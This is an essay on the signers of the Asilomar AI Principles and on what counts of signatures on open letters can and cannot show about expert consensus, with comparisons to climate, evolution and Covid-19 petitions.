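LeCun is the best-known sceptic on the list. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a page for newcomers to the subject, gives him as an example of a signer sceptical of existential risk. He is one of the three "godfathers of A.I.", and Fortune (2023) reported that the other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall.

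Someone with LeCun's views can accept all 23 principles for the reasons given above, so he need not have changed his mind or signed carelessly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, signed the same list, and both men had signed the research-priorities letter two years earlier. LeCun's signature shows that he was willing to put his name to a text that treats existential risk as a subject for planning. This is informative because some critics consider even discussing that risk harmful. The signature doesn't show how large he thought the risk was.

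Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained his reservations in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the principles. He agreed with Capability Caution because he opposes strong or unjustified assumptions about anything, then added, "Yet this principle bothers me". He thought it implied an immediate danger of AI becoming superhumanly intelligent, which he considered a distraction from bigger and nearer problems, such as job losses. He was also much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people than about a system deciding to do it on its own.

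Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, commented on the same principle. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where people assume the worst case by default, and argued that we should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that. Weld had disliked what he read as a suggestion that superhuman AI was imminent. The principle only tells people not to assume an upper limit, but Yampolskiy wanted them to plan as if there were none. Both men signed, so both count as agreeing in a total of signatures.

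The philosopher Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University had more objections than Weld. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he supported the Risks principle in general but worried about the word "commensurate". He said that a catastrophe that would affect everyone but has a probability of 0.000001% would "break" an expected-utility calculation because the numbers are so large. For 8 billion people, that probability gives 80 expected deaths. Including, say, 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future raises the figure to 100 million, and the tiny risk starts to look like one of the world's most urgent problems. Signers who agree on the probability could still disagree enormously about the "expected impact" because they disagree about whom to count.

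Lin also objected to two principles unrelated to extinction. The Research Goal principle is that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", and the Shared Benefit principle is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Lin thought both implied consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their results. That view might justify severely harming a small group if everyone else gained enough, and it leaves little room for rights and duties. He thought the Common Good principle was good but broad, since people would first have to work out which ethical values they share.

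Lin signed because he saw the list as "something like a meta-analysis" of principles that other groups had already published, and thought the field needed someone to consolidate them. He thought the principles still needed clarifying but were heading in the right direction. He therefore signed partly to support the project of writing principles, even though there were at least three sentences in the list that he did not agree with.

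Other signers thought some principles didn't go far enough. Francesca Rossi of IBM said the principle closest to her heart was value alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. But the text covers only "highly autonomous" systems, and she wanted it to include systems that work closely with people who make the final decisions. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, thought AI would bring profound change even before it was "advanced".

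FLI published comments from nine signers alongside its account of the conference, and only three discussed a longer-term principle. Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, chose Shared Prosperity and talked about the danger of people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. Two signers chose the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and one of them, Toby Walsh, worried about "stupid AI" that cannot tell civilians from combatants. These comments suggest that many people signed for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, though FLI selected the excerpts and some of these signers discussed other principles in their full interviews.

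The Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have hidden any of this disagreement. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* linked to interviews with 15 people and told readers to "feel free to disagree, just do so politely". The interviews show that a person could sign, object to several principles in public and stay on the list, but they can't show what proportion of the thousands of signers had reservations.

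### How the count grew

The principles went online in January 2017, although FLI's page gives their publication date as 11 August. GeekWire reported hundreds of signers that January. By the end of the month there were over 1,500, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). A report by Inverse was one of the first to separate AI and robotics researchers from the other signers.

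| Date or place of the count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January 2017 | Not given | Not given | Over 1,500 |
| Early report by Inverse | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 |
| Undated text on FLI's page | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 |
| Copy of the list, August 2018 | 1,273 | 2,541 | 3,814 |
| California resolution, June 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 |
| Counter on FLI's page, April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 5,720 |

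The figure "more than 2,500" in some descriptions of the principles refers to the signers who were not AI or robotics researchers, of whom there were 2,541 in August 2018. It is easy to mistake for the total number of signers or the number of experts. *Asilomar AI Principles* (Mind Matters, 2021) used the figure for this group when it listed 1,200 AI researchers and "2,500 other businesspeople and academics". That description is more specific than FLI's own label, "others".

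FLI's page has two different totals. The counter at the top shows 5,720 signatures, while the text further down lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, which is 2,178 fewer. FLI most likely updated the counter but not the text. A journalist who copied the lower figures would be citing a count from before August 2018.

The counter may also be out of date. The California resolution of June 2023 gives figures of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to 5,720, the same total the counter showed almost three years later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still invites visitors to sign. Perhaps nobody has done so since 2023, but it seems more likely that the counter has stopped or that FLI no longer processes new names.

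Researchers' share of the list has also fallen, from 38% in the Inverse report to 31% in June 2023, which is still about twice their share of the 2015 autonomous-weapons letter. The Asilomar list is therefore fairly specialised for an open statement, but most of its signatories are not AI researchers, even if all the labels are accurate.

### How California turned "others" into "leaders"

In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the principles. He told the news site Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the list and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed it, as Nick-Kearney reported in *Kiley*. The head of AI at Facebook was presumably LeCun, so Kiley was using a sceptic's signature to recommend the principles. This was fair enough, because he wanted lawmakers to start discussing AI and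 did not claim that the signers feared extinction.

The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), described the signers less carefully. It called the 1,200 AI and robotics researchers "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers" and the remaining signers "leaders in government, industry, and academia". FLI's newsletter gives a much better idea of who the remaining signers were. The form was open to the public, and FLI had invited newsletter readers to join the "researchers and concerned citizens" who had already signed.

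Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records that the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with 73 sponsors in all. As a concurrent resolution, it expressed the opinion of the two houses but created no legal duties. The day after the Senate vote, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named eleven prominent signers and added "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". The list then had about 3,800 names in total, so FLI was counting as researchers and experts some 2,500 signers it had itself classified as "others".

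In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. The text in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) describes the signers as "1797 AI and robotics researchers and 3923 leaders in government, industry, and academia". The numbers match FLI's count, but the resolution again describes FLI's "others" as leaders. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis written for lawmakers, goes further. Its summary describes the signers as almost 1,800 of the "world's leading AI researchers" and almost 4,000 leaders. Its introduction refers to "world leaders in government, industry, and academia", which a lawmaker who read only the introduction might have taken to mean presidents and prime ministers.

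The analysis was more accurate about the principles themselves. It distinguished them from the extinction statement of May 2023, noting that the resolution did not "speak specifically to the existential threat". No organisation had registered support or opposition. The committee approved the resolution 10–0 and sent it to the consent calendar, which is for uncontroversial measures. The Assembly adopted it 74–0 on 14 August.

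ACR 96 then stalled in the Senate, which referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August 2023. That is the last action CalMatters records, and the resolution's status is "Failed". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024 in the entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). This appears to be a mistake, since the legislative history shows no Senate vote. California therefore endorsed the principles once, in 2018, and the second attempt passed only one house.

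A third resolution, AJR 6 from May 2023, cited the principles in support of a much stronger measure. It urged the US government to impose the moratorium that the pause letter had asked for and, like the letter, quoted the "widely endorsed" Asilomar principles. According to CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023), the Assembly referred it to the privacy committee and it went no further. The same committee unanimously approved ACR 96 two months later. Lawmakers who supported the principles evidently didn't feel bound to support a pause.

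### Did the agreement exist?

FLI's stated purpose for the conference was "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". The wording allows that there might be no shared vision, but the method could hardly have shown this. If organisers collect enough proposals, let people soften them and discard any with less than 90% support, some will almost always survive. People who disagree about every important question in AI could still agree that AI systems should be safe. Lin made much the same point about the Safety principle when he asked, "Who can object to the safety one?"

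Alexander doubted the agreement for a different reason. He thought the conference had been a great success at making AI safety research respectable. One speaker described a postdoc who studied the subject secretly for fear of his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. Prominent AI researchers, including many who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, watched respected colleagues call for "breaking the taboo" and receive applause. Alexander thought this created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

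The postdoc's story and Alexander's joke describe two possibilities. If many researchers were privately interested in safety, the conference let them discover that they already agreed. If some of the audience disagreed but stayed quiet, everyone else may have overestimated the support. We can't tell from Alexander's account which was more common, because he was one attendee writing informally and the conference discouraged detailed reports of who said what. His doubt was also about the claim that alignment research is valuable, which is much weaker than the claim that AI might cause extinction.

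Slate Star Codex gives more detail on how the attendees debated the principles. Alexander considered most of them "generic platitudes". The attendees were supposed to discuss them over lunch, suggest changes and decide which ones to support. If every table had covered all 23 principles, a three-hour lunch would have allowed less than eight minutes for each. At Alexander's table, a philosopher from Harvard explained the moral ideas behind each suggestion and guided the group to an answer. His friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to strong emotional involvement, and his girlfriend heard that people at some tables had nearly come to blows. The attendees evidently had real disagreements, but a list of principles with at least 90% support would not show them.

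Blue and Hogan criticize the conference for leaving people out. They compare it with a 1975 meeting at the same venue, where about 140 scientists, mainly molecular biologists, discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. That meeting led to safety guidelines, and scientists often cite it as a model of responsible self-regulation, but critics say it let experts decide what the public should worry about. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI repeated this mistake and made it worse by giving a large role to people with a financial interest in AI. The public could watch the talks afterwards but had no influence on the agenda or the principles.

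They list several critics of AI's present harms who neither attended the conference nor signed the principles, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. The list would be more persuasive if they had established whether FLI invited these people and whether any of them declined. They also include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which could not have attended because Gebru founded it only in 2021. But their main objection is sound, because a vote among invited guests can't show how people who weren't invited would have voted, and these scholars would probably have wanted different principles.

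I think Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they describe the conference as focused on existential risks and doomsday speculation.

Eighteen of the 23 principles cover matters other than longer-term AI issues, including privacy, the use of AI in courts and the sharing of wealth. In his account of the conference, Alexander joked that the organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence between less controversial subjects so that researchers could tell their friends they had come for the other subjects.

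Blue and Hogan also found problems in the wording of the less controversial principles. The Personal Privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate, but not over data that others collect about them. The principles on cooperation between researchers and policymakers assume that harmony is desirable, but regulators may need to oppose the companies they regulate. A privacy campaigner or a trade unionist at the conference might have raised these points. Many attendees doubted that superintelligence was coming, but probably few thought that discussing it drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

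## What a count of signatures can establish

California's lawmakers cited the 1,797 AI and robotics researchers on the Asilomar list as evidence that the field supported the principles. Whether 1,797 is a lot depends on three figures the list doesn't include: how many such researchers there are, how many of them had heard of the principles, and how many of those who agreed chose to sign.

### The numbers behind a total

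The number of signers from a group is the product of four quantities:

Signers = N × a × p × s

- N is the denominator, the number of people in the group the list is said to speak for.
- a is the share of that group who hear about the statement, from the organiser or from anyone else.
- p is the share of those people who agree with the text.
- s is the share of the people who agree who then sign.

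Someone who cites a list as proof of consensus is making a claim about what share of a group agrees with the statement. But dividing the number of signers by the size of the group gives the share who heard about the statement, agreed with it and signed it. The two shares are equal only if everyone in the group heard about the statement and everyone who agreed signed it.

Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers and 1,800 of them sign a letter. Two very different fields could produce this result:

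| | Everyone agrees | One in ten agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers in the field (N) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who hear about the letter (a) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of those who agree (p) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the agreeing who sign (s) | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Signers | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Two research fields of the same size could produce equally long lists of signatures despite very different levels of agreement with a letter. In the first, half the researchers never see the letter. The other half all agree with it, but most don't sign because they are busy, dislike open letters or worry about what their employer would think. In the second, everyone sees the letter and 90% reject it, but the 10% who agree are so keen that nine in ten of them sign.

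If all 1,800 signers belong to the field and agree with the text, at least 9% of the field agrees with it. The count doesn't set a maximum, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or have a habit of not signing anything. A critic who infers that the other 91% disagree makes the same mistake as a supporter who infers a consensus, since both assume they know the views of people who didn't sign.

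Even the minimum is too high if some signers are outside the group or don't agree with the text. If 600 of the 1,800 signers work in other fields, and 200 of the rest signed without accepting the main claim, the minimum drops to 1,000 out of 20,000, or 5%. Some people on the list may not have signed at all. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which disputed the consensus on climate change, listed 105 signers, but 12 of them denied having signed it, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*.

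People may also sign under pressure, which raises the count without raising p. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that when academic leaders encourage their staff to sign, junior researchers may go along to avoid seeming defiant.

### How few of those who agree may sign

A signing rate of 18% is realistic, since climate science has a real case with a similar figure. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) looked at 619 contributors to the physical-science volume of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of these, 117 (19%) had signed at least one of four public statements calling for action on climate change, and one had signed a sceptical statement.

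The IPCC scientists almost certainly agreed that humans are causing warming, even though only 19% of them had signed any of the statements. They helped write the report that set out the evidence, and Anderegg and colleagues reasonably assumed that anyone who rejected its basic conclusions would have withdrawn. Some of the about 500 who signed nothing may not have known about the statements. Others may have accepted the science but not wanted to endorse a policy, since the statements were about what governments should do. A count of signatures would have missed all of these scientists, who made up four-fifths of the group.

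### Self-selection

Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to be counted. The formula doesn't capture all of this bias because it uses a single value of s for everyone who agrees, although people who feel strongly are much more likely to sign.

Suppose everyone in the same field of 20,000 hears about the letter. Two thousand researchers agree strongly, and 60% of them sign. Another 12,000 agree mildly, and 5% of them sign. The remaining 6,000 disagree. The first group provides 1,200 signatures and the second 600, so the total is again 1,800. Two-thirds of the signers agree strongly, compared with one in seven of all the researchers who agree. A journalist who interviewed a few signers would probably conclude that the field was far more alarmed than it is.

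Collecting more signatures doesn't correct for self-selection. Chance errors shrink as a random sample grows, so 2,000 people give a better estimate than 200. But a self-selected list of 20,000 can be as unrepresentative as one of 200, because the same kinds of people keep signing.

Self-selection can also make a view look rarer than it is. Anderegg and colleagues point out that some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements and that some scientists refuse on principle. Many leading AI researchers work for companies with a stake in the outcome, so a letter criticising those companies may well lack the signatures of people who privately agree with it. Nobody can tell from the list which of these biases is larger.

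### Choosing a denominator for "AI researchers"

There is no official register of AI researchers, so anyone who wants to count them has to define the group first. A sensible starting point is everyone who had a paper at the main machine-learning conferences in a given year, because the conferences publish their names and anyone can check which signers are among them. But this definition includes a student who helped with one experiment, and it excludes a company scientist whose employer keeps her work secret and a professor who happened not to publish that year.

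Conference attendance is easier to look up but makes a worse denominator. Attendees include recruiters, journalists and hardware vendors, while many authors do not attend. Without a list of attendees, nobody can check how many of them signed.

The choice of comparison group greatly affects the result. The next table compares a list of 1,800 signers with three groups, using only invented numbers to show the effect.

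| Group | Size | Share if all 1,800 signers belonged to it | Signers who actually belong to it | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers with at least 20 AI papers | 4,000 | 45% | 300 | 7.5% |
| Authors at leading conferences in one year | 20,000 | 9% | 1,200 | 6% |
| Anyone who co-wrote an AI paper in the past five years | 200,000 | 0.9% | 1,600 | 0.8% |

The 45% in the first row is the number of names on the list divided by the size of a small elite, most of whom did not sign. The count must include only signers who meet the definition of the group. Someone who picks the group after seeing the list can get almost any percentage they like, so it is better to choose the group first.

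The signatures and the count of the field can also cover different periods. A list that has been open for six years includes people who have since left the field, while a conference's author list covers a single year. If the field has grown since people signed, dividing old signatures by a recent count of the field will make support look lower than it was at the time.

The right group to count also depends on the claim. A broad group of authors is appropriate for the claim that AI researchers agree with a letter, but for the claim that people who have studied the risk agree with it, it would be better to count only researchers who work on AI safety. Many of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried, though, so even unanimous support among them would be weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

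### How to check who the signers are

Checking signatories' expertise requires evidence about each person instead of the organiser's labels. Checking everyone on a list of 30,000 names would take months, but a random sample is enough for most purposes. The sample has to come from the whole list because organisers put the most eminent people at the top.

Next, the checker searches a publication database for each sampled person, using both name and employer. Common names are a problem, since a search may credit one Wei Zhang with the work of several others. People without a match should go in a separate category, because some will be engineers who know a great deal about AI but publish nothing. The checker then records each person's field, because papers on computer vision, the economics of automation and medieval law are not equally relevant to a letter about halting AI training.

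Suppose someone samples 400 of the 31,810 signers of the pause letter and finds that 60 of them, or 15%, have published at a leading machine-learning conference. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between about 11.5% and 18.5%, or between roughly 3,700 and 5,900 signers. This estimate would be far more useful than the total number of signatures, and a few people could produce it in a week or two.

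A study of mathematicians compared signature lists in more detail. In 2019 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the diversity statements that some universities require from job applicants, and three open letters about her article drew more than 1,400 signatures. *Data Analysis of the Responses to Professor Abigail Thompson's Statement* (2020) was written after its authors noticed that they recognised far more names on some of the letters than on others and wanted to see whether they could measure the difference.

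The two researchers compared the signers' ages, genders and citations. For one set of comparisons, they included only professors at major research universities, to avoid comparing professors with graduate students. They also calculated citations per year, because older mathematicians have had longer to accumulate them. One of the researchers had signed one of the letters, which they disclosed. Their method would work for AI lists, but it measures how much signers are cited, not whether they are right.

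### The Oregon Petition

The Oregon Petition is a classic example of a long list that proves little about expert opinion. Arthur Robinson of the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small research group, launched it in 1998 to urge the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut greenhouse gases. Its signers endorsed the statement that there is no convincing evidence that these gases will cause catastrophic heating. By 2013 it had 31,487 signers, including 9,029 with PhDs.

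Signers needed a science degree or something equivalent, so the natural comparison is with everyone in the United States who has one. Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical claims, quotes the misinformation researcher John Cook as saying that the signers made up less than 1% of US science graduates. That would require at least 3.1 million graduates, which is easy to believe, since American universities awarded about 870,000 degrees in agriculture and natural resources alone over roughly four decades. Cook uses the term "magnified minority" for the technique of making a few dissenters look like a large body of experts.

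The petition's own breakdown by field further weakens its claim to expertise. Of the 31,487 signers, 10,102 were in engineering and general science, 3,046 in medicine and 39, or about 0.1%, in climatology. A broader category of atmospheric, environmental and earth sciences includes 3,805 signers, or 12%, so the share of relevant experts varies a hundredfold depending on who counts as one.

In 2001 Scientific American checked a sample. About 1,400 signers at the time claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and the magazine picked 30 of them at random. It managed to identify 26:

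- Eleven stood by their signatures. Three of these had relevant expertise, including one who was doing climate research at the time, and the other eight had signed after an informal look at the evidence.
- Six said they would no longer sign.
- Three didn't remember the petition.
- One had died.
- Five did not reply to repeated messages.

From this, the magazine roughly estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, a number it called respectable but a small fraction of the field. The estimate appears to be based on only three people who had relevant expertise and still agreed with the petition. With a sample this small, the real figure could be anywhere from a few dozen to more than 400. The check was still worth doing, because even the top of that range is far below 31,487.

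The petition's 31,000 signatures represent less than 1% of American science graduates, so they cannot show that scientists in general doubt climate change. They also don't show that the other 99% reject the petition, since most of them probably never received it. Evidence that scientists in general do not doubt climate change has to come from other sources.

### Using signatures to classify climate researchers

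Anderegg and colleagues used signature lists differently, to compare the expertise of researchers convinced by the evidence for human-caused warming with that of unconvinced researchers. Everyone in the unconvinced group had signed a sceptical statement. The convinced group combined the signers of four statements with the IPCC authors. They looked up the publications and citations of the 1,372 researchers in the two groups in Google Scholar.

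They then set a minimum of 20 climate papers. According to The Journalist's Resource, 908 of the 1,372 researchers met it. Scientific American reported that the minimum excluded roughly 80% of the unconvinced, leaving 93, which implies that there were about 465 of them to begin with. The unconvinced share of the sample therefore shrinks as the bar rises:

| Researchers counted | Unconvinced | Share |
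| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,372 | About 465 | About 34% |
| The 908 with at least 20 climate papers | 93 | 10% |
| The 200 with the most climate papers | 5 | 2.5% |
| The top 50 | 1 | 2% |

None of these percentages is an estimate of opinion among all climate scientists. The 34% depends on how many statements the researchers found on each side, and they searched for sceptical statements over a long period to make that group as complete as possible. The trend down the table is more informative, because the unconvinced share would have stayed roughly the same at every level if the two groups had been equally expert.

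One of many objections to the study was that it ignored everyone who had neither signed a statement nor worked on the IPCC report. Anderegg and colleagues accepted this and replied that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They cited two surveys that had questioned climate researchers directly and found similar levels of agreement. This was a good answer, but it means the surveys, not the signatures, supported the claim about the field as a whole.

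Other critics thought signatures were a poor way to sort people. One researcher complained that the study had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992. Anderegg and colleagues answered that relying on what scientists had chosen to sign was more objective than interpreting their work. They added that moving him to the other group would strengthen the result, since he was the one unconvinced researcher in the top 50. They also found that only three of the 1,372 researchers were in both groups, and that two of them had signed a statement they did not support. The groups were evidently distinct, but a signer could still have changed his mind in 18 years.

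Critics also disputed who counts as an expert. Some argued that the study should have included only researchers who work on detecting climate change and identifying its causes. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would shrink the convinced group substantially and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one, so a narrower definition would have strengthened their conclusion. In AI, a narrower definition could strengthen or weaken a conclusion, because researchers disagree about whether people who build language models, people who study their failures or people who do neither are best placed to judge an extinction risk.

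The climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig wrote on their blog, RealClimate, that it was legitimate to examine the credentials of people who publicly claim expertise, and that the study's rankings looked reasonable. But they warned that citation counts have well-known problems, mostly when comparing different fields, and that the database almost certainly contained mix-ups between people with similar names. They also noted that greater expertise among the people calling for emissions cuts did not prove that cuts were the right policy.

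Steig was more critical than Schmidt of the way the underlying database classified people, and some commentators called it a blacklist. Anderegg and colleagues rejected the word, pointing out that they had published no names and had only combined lists that the signers had chosen to join. Anyone who checks an AI list will face the same complaint, particularly if the list includes employees who have criticised their industry. Publishing totals by field, without ranking named people, would avoid most of the harm.

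### Project Steve

One clever way to compare signature lists began as a joke. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, collected hundreds of signatures for a statement of scientific dissent from Darwinism. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, replied in 2003 with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve could sign. Variants of the name, such as Stephanie, Esteban and the Finnish Tapani, also qualified.

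According to NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*, about 1.6% of men and 0.4% of women in the United States have a suitable name, which is roughly 1% of the population. NCSE's *The Kilosteve* (2009) concludes that each Steve represents about 100 potential signers. The first 220 signatures therefore implied at least 22,000 supporters, and the 1,488 collected by March 2023 would imply nearly 150,000.

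The method works because a scientist's first name has almost nothing to do with their opinion of evolution. In effect, NCSE collected signatures only from a roughly random 1% of scientists. Multiplying the count by 100 therefore estimates how many scientists would have signed if NCSE had approached people with other names in the same way. We can't determine p from this estimate, however. NCSE says "at least" because some scientists named Steve who accept evolution never heard of the project.

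The multiplier is also approximate. If 70% of scientists were men, about 1.24% would have a suitable name, and 1,488 signatures would represent 120,000 scientists instead of 149,000. Some signers live outside the United States, where Steves are probably rarer, so each would represent more than 100 colleagues.

These errors hardly matter because the gap between the two lists is so large. In April 2012 there were 1,202 Steves, representing about 120,000 scientists, while the Discovery Institute's list had 840 people of any name. If only one in a hundred doubters signed, out of fear for their careers, while half of all supporters did, there would be 84,000 doubters and about 240,000 supporters, who would still make up 74% of the total. The comparison can hold even under very unfavourable assumptions about who signs, which is rarely true of a single list.

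David H. Bailey checked the expertise of both groups that month. He counted people who had a PhD or a professional position in a field closely related to evolution, such as genetics, geology or zoology. On NCSE's list, 708 people (58.9%) qualified, compared with 258 (30.7%) on the Discovery Institute's. NCSE's own count in 2006 found that 54% of the Steves worked in biology, or 61% if related fields such as medicine and forestry were included. Even for a list with good records, the share of experts changes by several percentage points depending on how expertise is defined.

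NCSE presented the project as a parody and wrote that its signers "realize that science is not conducted by voting". The idea could be applied to AI quite easily. An organiser could choose a few first names at random, try to contact every conference author with one of those names, and report how many signed, declined or did not reply. Including the refusals would make the result more like a survey.

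### The rival Covid-19 declarations

Two statements in autumn 2020 proposed opposing strategies for the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed protecting high-risk people while others lived more normally. The John Snow Memorandum rejected this, saying that it might be unachievable and that aiming for herd immunity through infection was unethical. Supporters of the memorandum often said that very few scientists with strong credentials had endorsed the declaration.

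In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), Ioannidis checked the key signers of the declaration and the memorandum against a database of the most cited scientists, generally limited to the top 2% of each field. The database included 21 of the declaration's 47 key signers (45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ioannidis also drew a random sample of 30 names from the longer list for each statement and found five top-cited scientists for the declaration and three for the memorandum. These samples are too small to show much. Five out of 30 is 17%, but that is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 35%. The samples also didn't cover the full lists. According to the declaration's site, 13,796 medical and public health scientists had signed by April 2021, but the site gave details for only 443, about 3% of them. To match this,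 he sampled from only the first 443 of the memorandum's 3,600 names.

The clearest result is that nearly half of the key signers on both lists were top-cited, compared with around a tenth of the other signers sampled (three of 26 on the declaration's list and two of 27 on the memorandum's). AI lists also tend to open with prominent people, so they may well follow the same pattern.

Among the top-cited key signers, 17 fields appeared only on the declaration's side, including philosophy, geography and meteorology, and four appeared only on the memorandum's side, including virology and tropical medicine. A count of top-cited scientists gives a leading meteorologist and a leading virologist equal weight. But as Ioannidis had argued in 2020, a virologist may know little about the economic and social effects of closing schools. Which mix of fields is better depends on whether the disputed claim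 is about the virus or about policy.

Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe report compared with the memorandum, and that citation data contradicted the idea that most knowledgeable scientists favoured the memorandum. The first conclusion follows from his figures, at least for the people who led the two efforts, but the second does not. As the statistician Andrew Gelman (2022) explained in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians*, Ioannidis set out to examine whether the declaration was a minority view among experts but measured only how expert its signers were.

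The database draws on about 8 million authors, so the top 2% includes some 160,000 scientists. If only one in ten worked in a relevant field, that would still be 16,000 people. Ioannidis identified 36 of them among the key signers of both statements. The other 15,964 could have overwhelmingly favoured either side without changing his results.

### Has anyone checked an AI list this way?

A search of research preprints found no study that matched the signers of an AI statement to their publications and reported how many were experts, but the search was limited and such a study may exist. The closest result was Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), which examined why people signed the pause letter rather than how much they knew about AI. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. They acknowledged "unabashed sampling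 bias" in who took part.

The lack of such a study is a little surprising, because the major AI lists would be easier to check than the Oregon Petition. Critics complained that the petition gave names without employers or titles, so nobody could verify them. FLI and CAIS usually publish signers' affiliations, and AI researchers put most of their papers online, though the anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* can't be checked this way. The available figures for experts on AI lists come from the organisers' own labels, which nobody independent seems to have tested.

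### What a list does prove

A list can refute the claim that no expert holds a view. If someone says that nobody who works at a leading AI company would publicly support developing tools to slow AI down, one genuine signature from such an employee on *Pacing the Frontier* proves them wrong. It doesn't matter how unusual the signer is, so the refutation holds even if signers are self-selected and we don't know how many experts there are in total. It requires only that the signature is real, that the signer has the relevant expertise and that the text contains the claim.

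This is also the best use of Ioannidis's results. He found 21 highly cited scientists among the key signers of the Great Barrington Declaration, so anyone who said that no such scientist supported it was wrong. The finding also makes it hard to dismiss the declaration's leaders as cranks without addressing their arguments.

But refuting "no expert believes this" is easy, and people on opposite sides of the same question can both do it. Bailey found 258 people with relevant qualifications on the Discovery Institute's list. Their signatures show that some qualified scientists will publicly dissent from Darwinism, but the overwhelming majority of biologists accept evolution.

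## What signers say they meant

If someone claims that no expert holds a view, an expert's signature refutes the claim only if the signer holds that view. The simplest way to find out is to ask the signers, but hardly anyone has. The most detailed attempt is *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec's study of early signers of the pause letter. They wrote it as MIT students for a course in spring 2023. It was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees all read and approved the passages about themselves.

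The researchers emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, then nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because they knew those emails would arrive. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%), 21 in interviews and most of the rest through online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

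### Few expected a pause

Almost none of the contributors had much hope that the laboratories would pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected a pause. Several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.

Some signers objected to nearly all of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, took a milder view, which Struckman and Kupiec considered typical. He found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

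Other signers did want the pause. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and let everyone breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, thought slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. They weren't confident the pause would happen either, but people often sign petitions for things they want and don't expect to get. Baeza-Yates's objection is therefore much better evidence of disagreement with the letter than Perilli's low expectations are.

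### Why they signed

Every contributor thought that AI development was moving too fast. Rosman said that software developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, said that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges wouldn't build one and let the public try it.

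Some signers hoped to help the companies slow down. A company that pauses alone falls behind, and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies didn't trust each other to stop. Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A hesitant executive can cite a public call from respected researchers when investors ask why a model is late. Perilli doubted that someone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

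Others were trying to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." John Edwards of Aston Business School had little faith in governments and thought they understood technology only as a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how quickly the US government was moving, though he expected it to mess things up.

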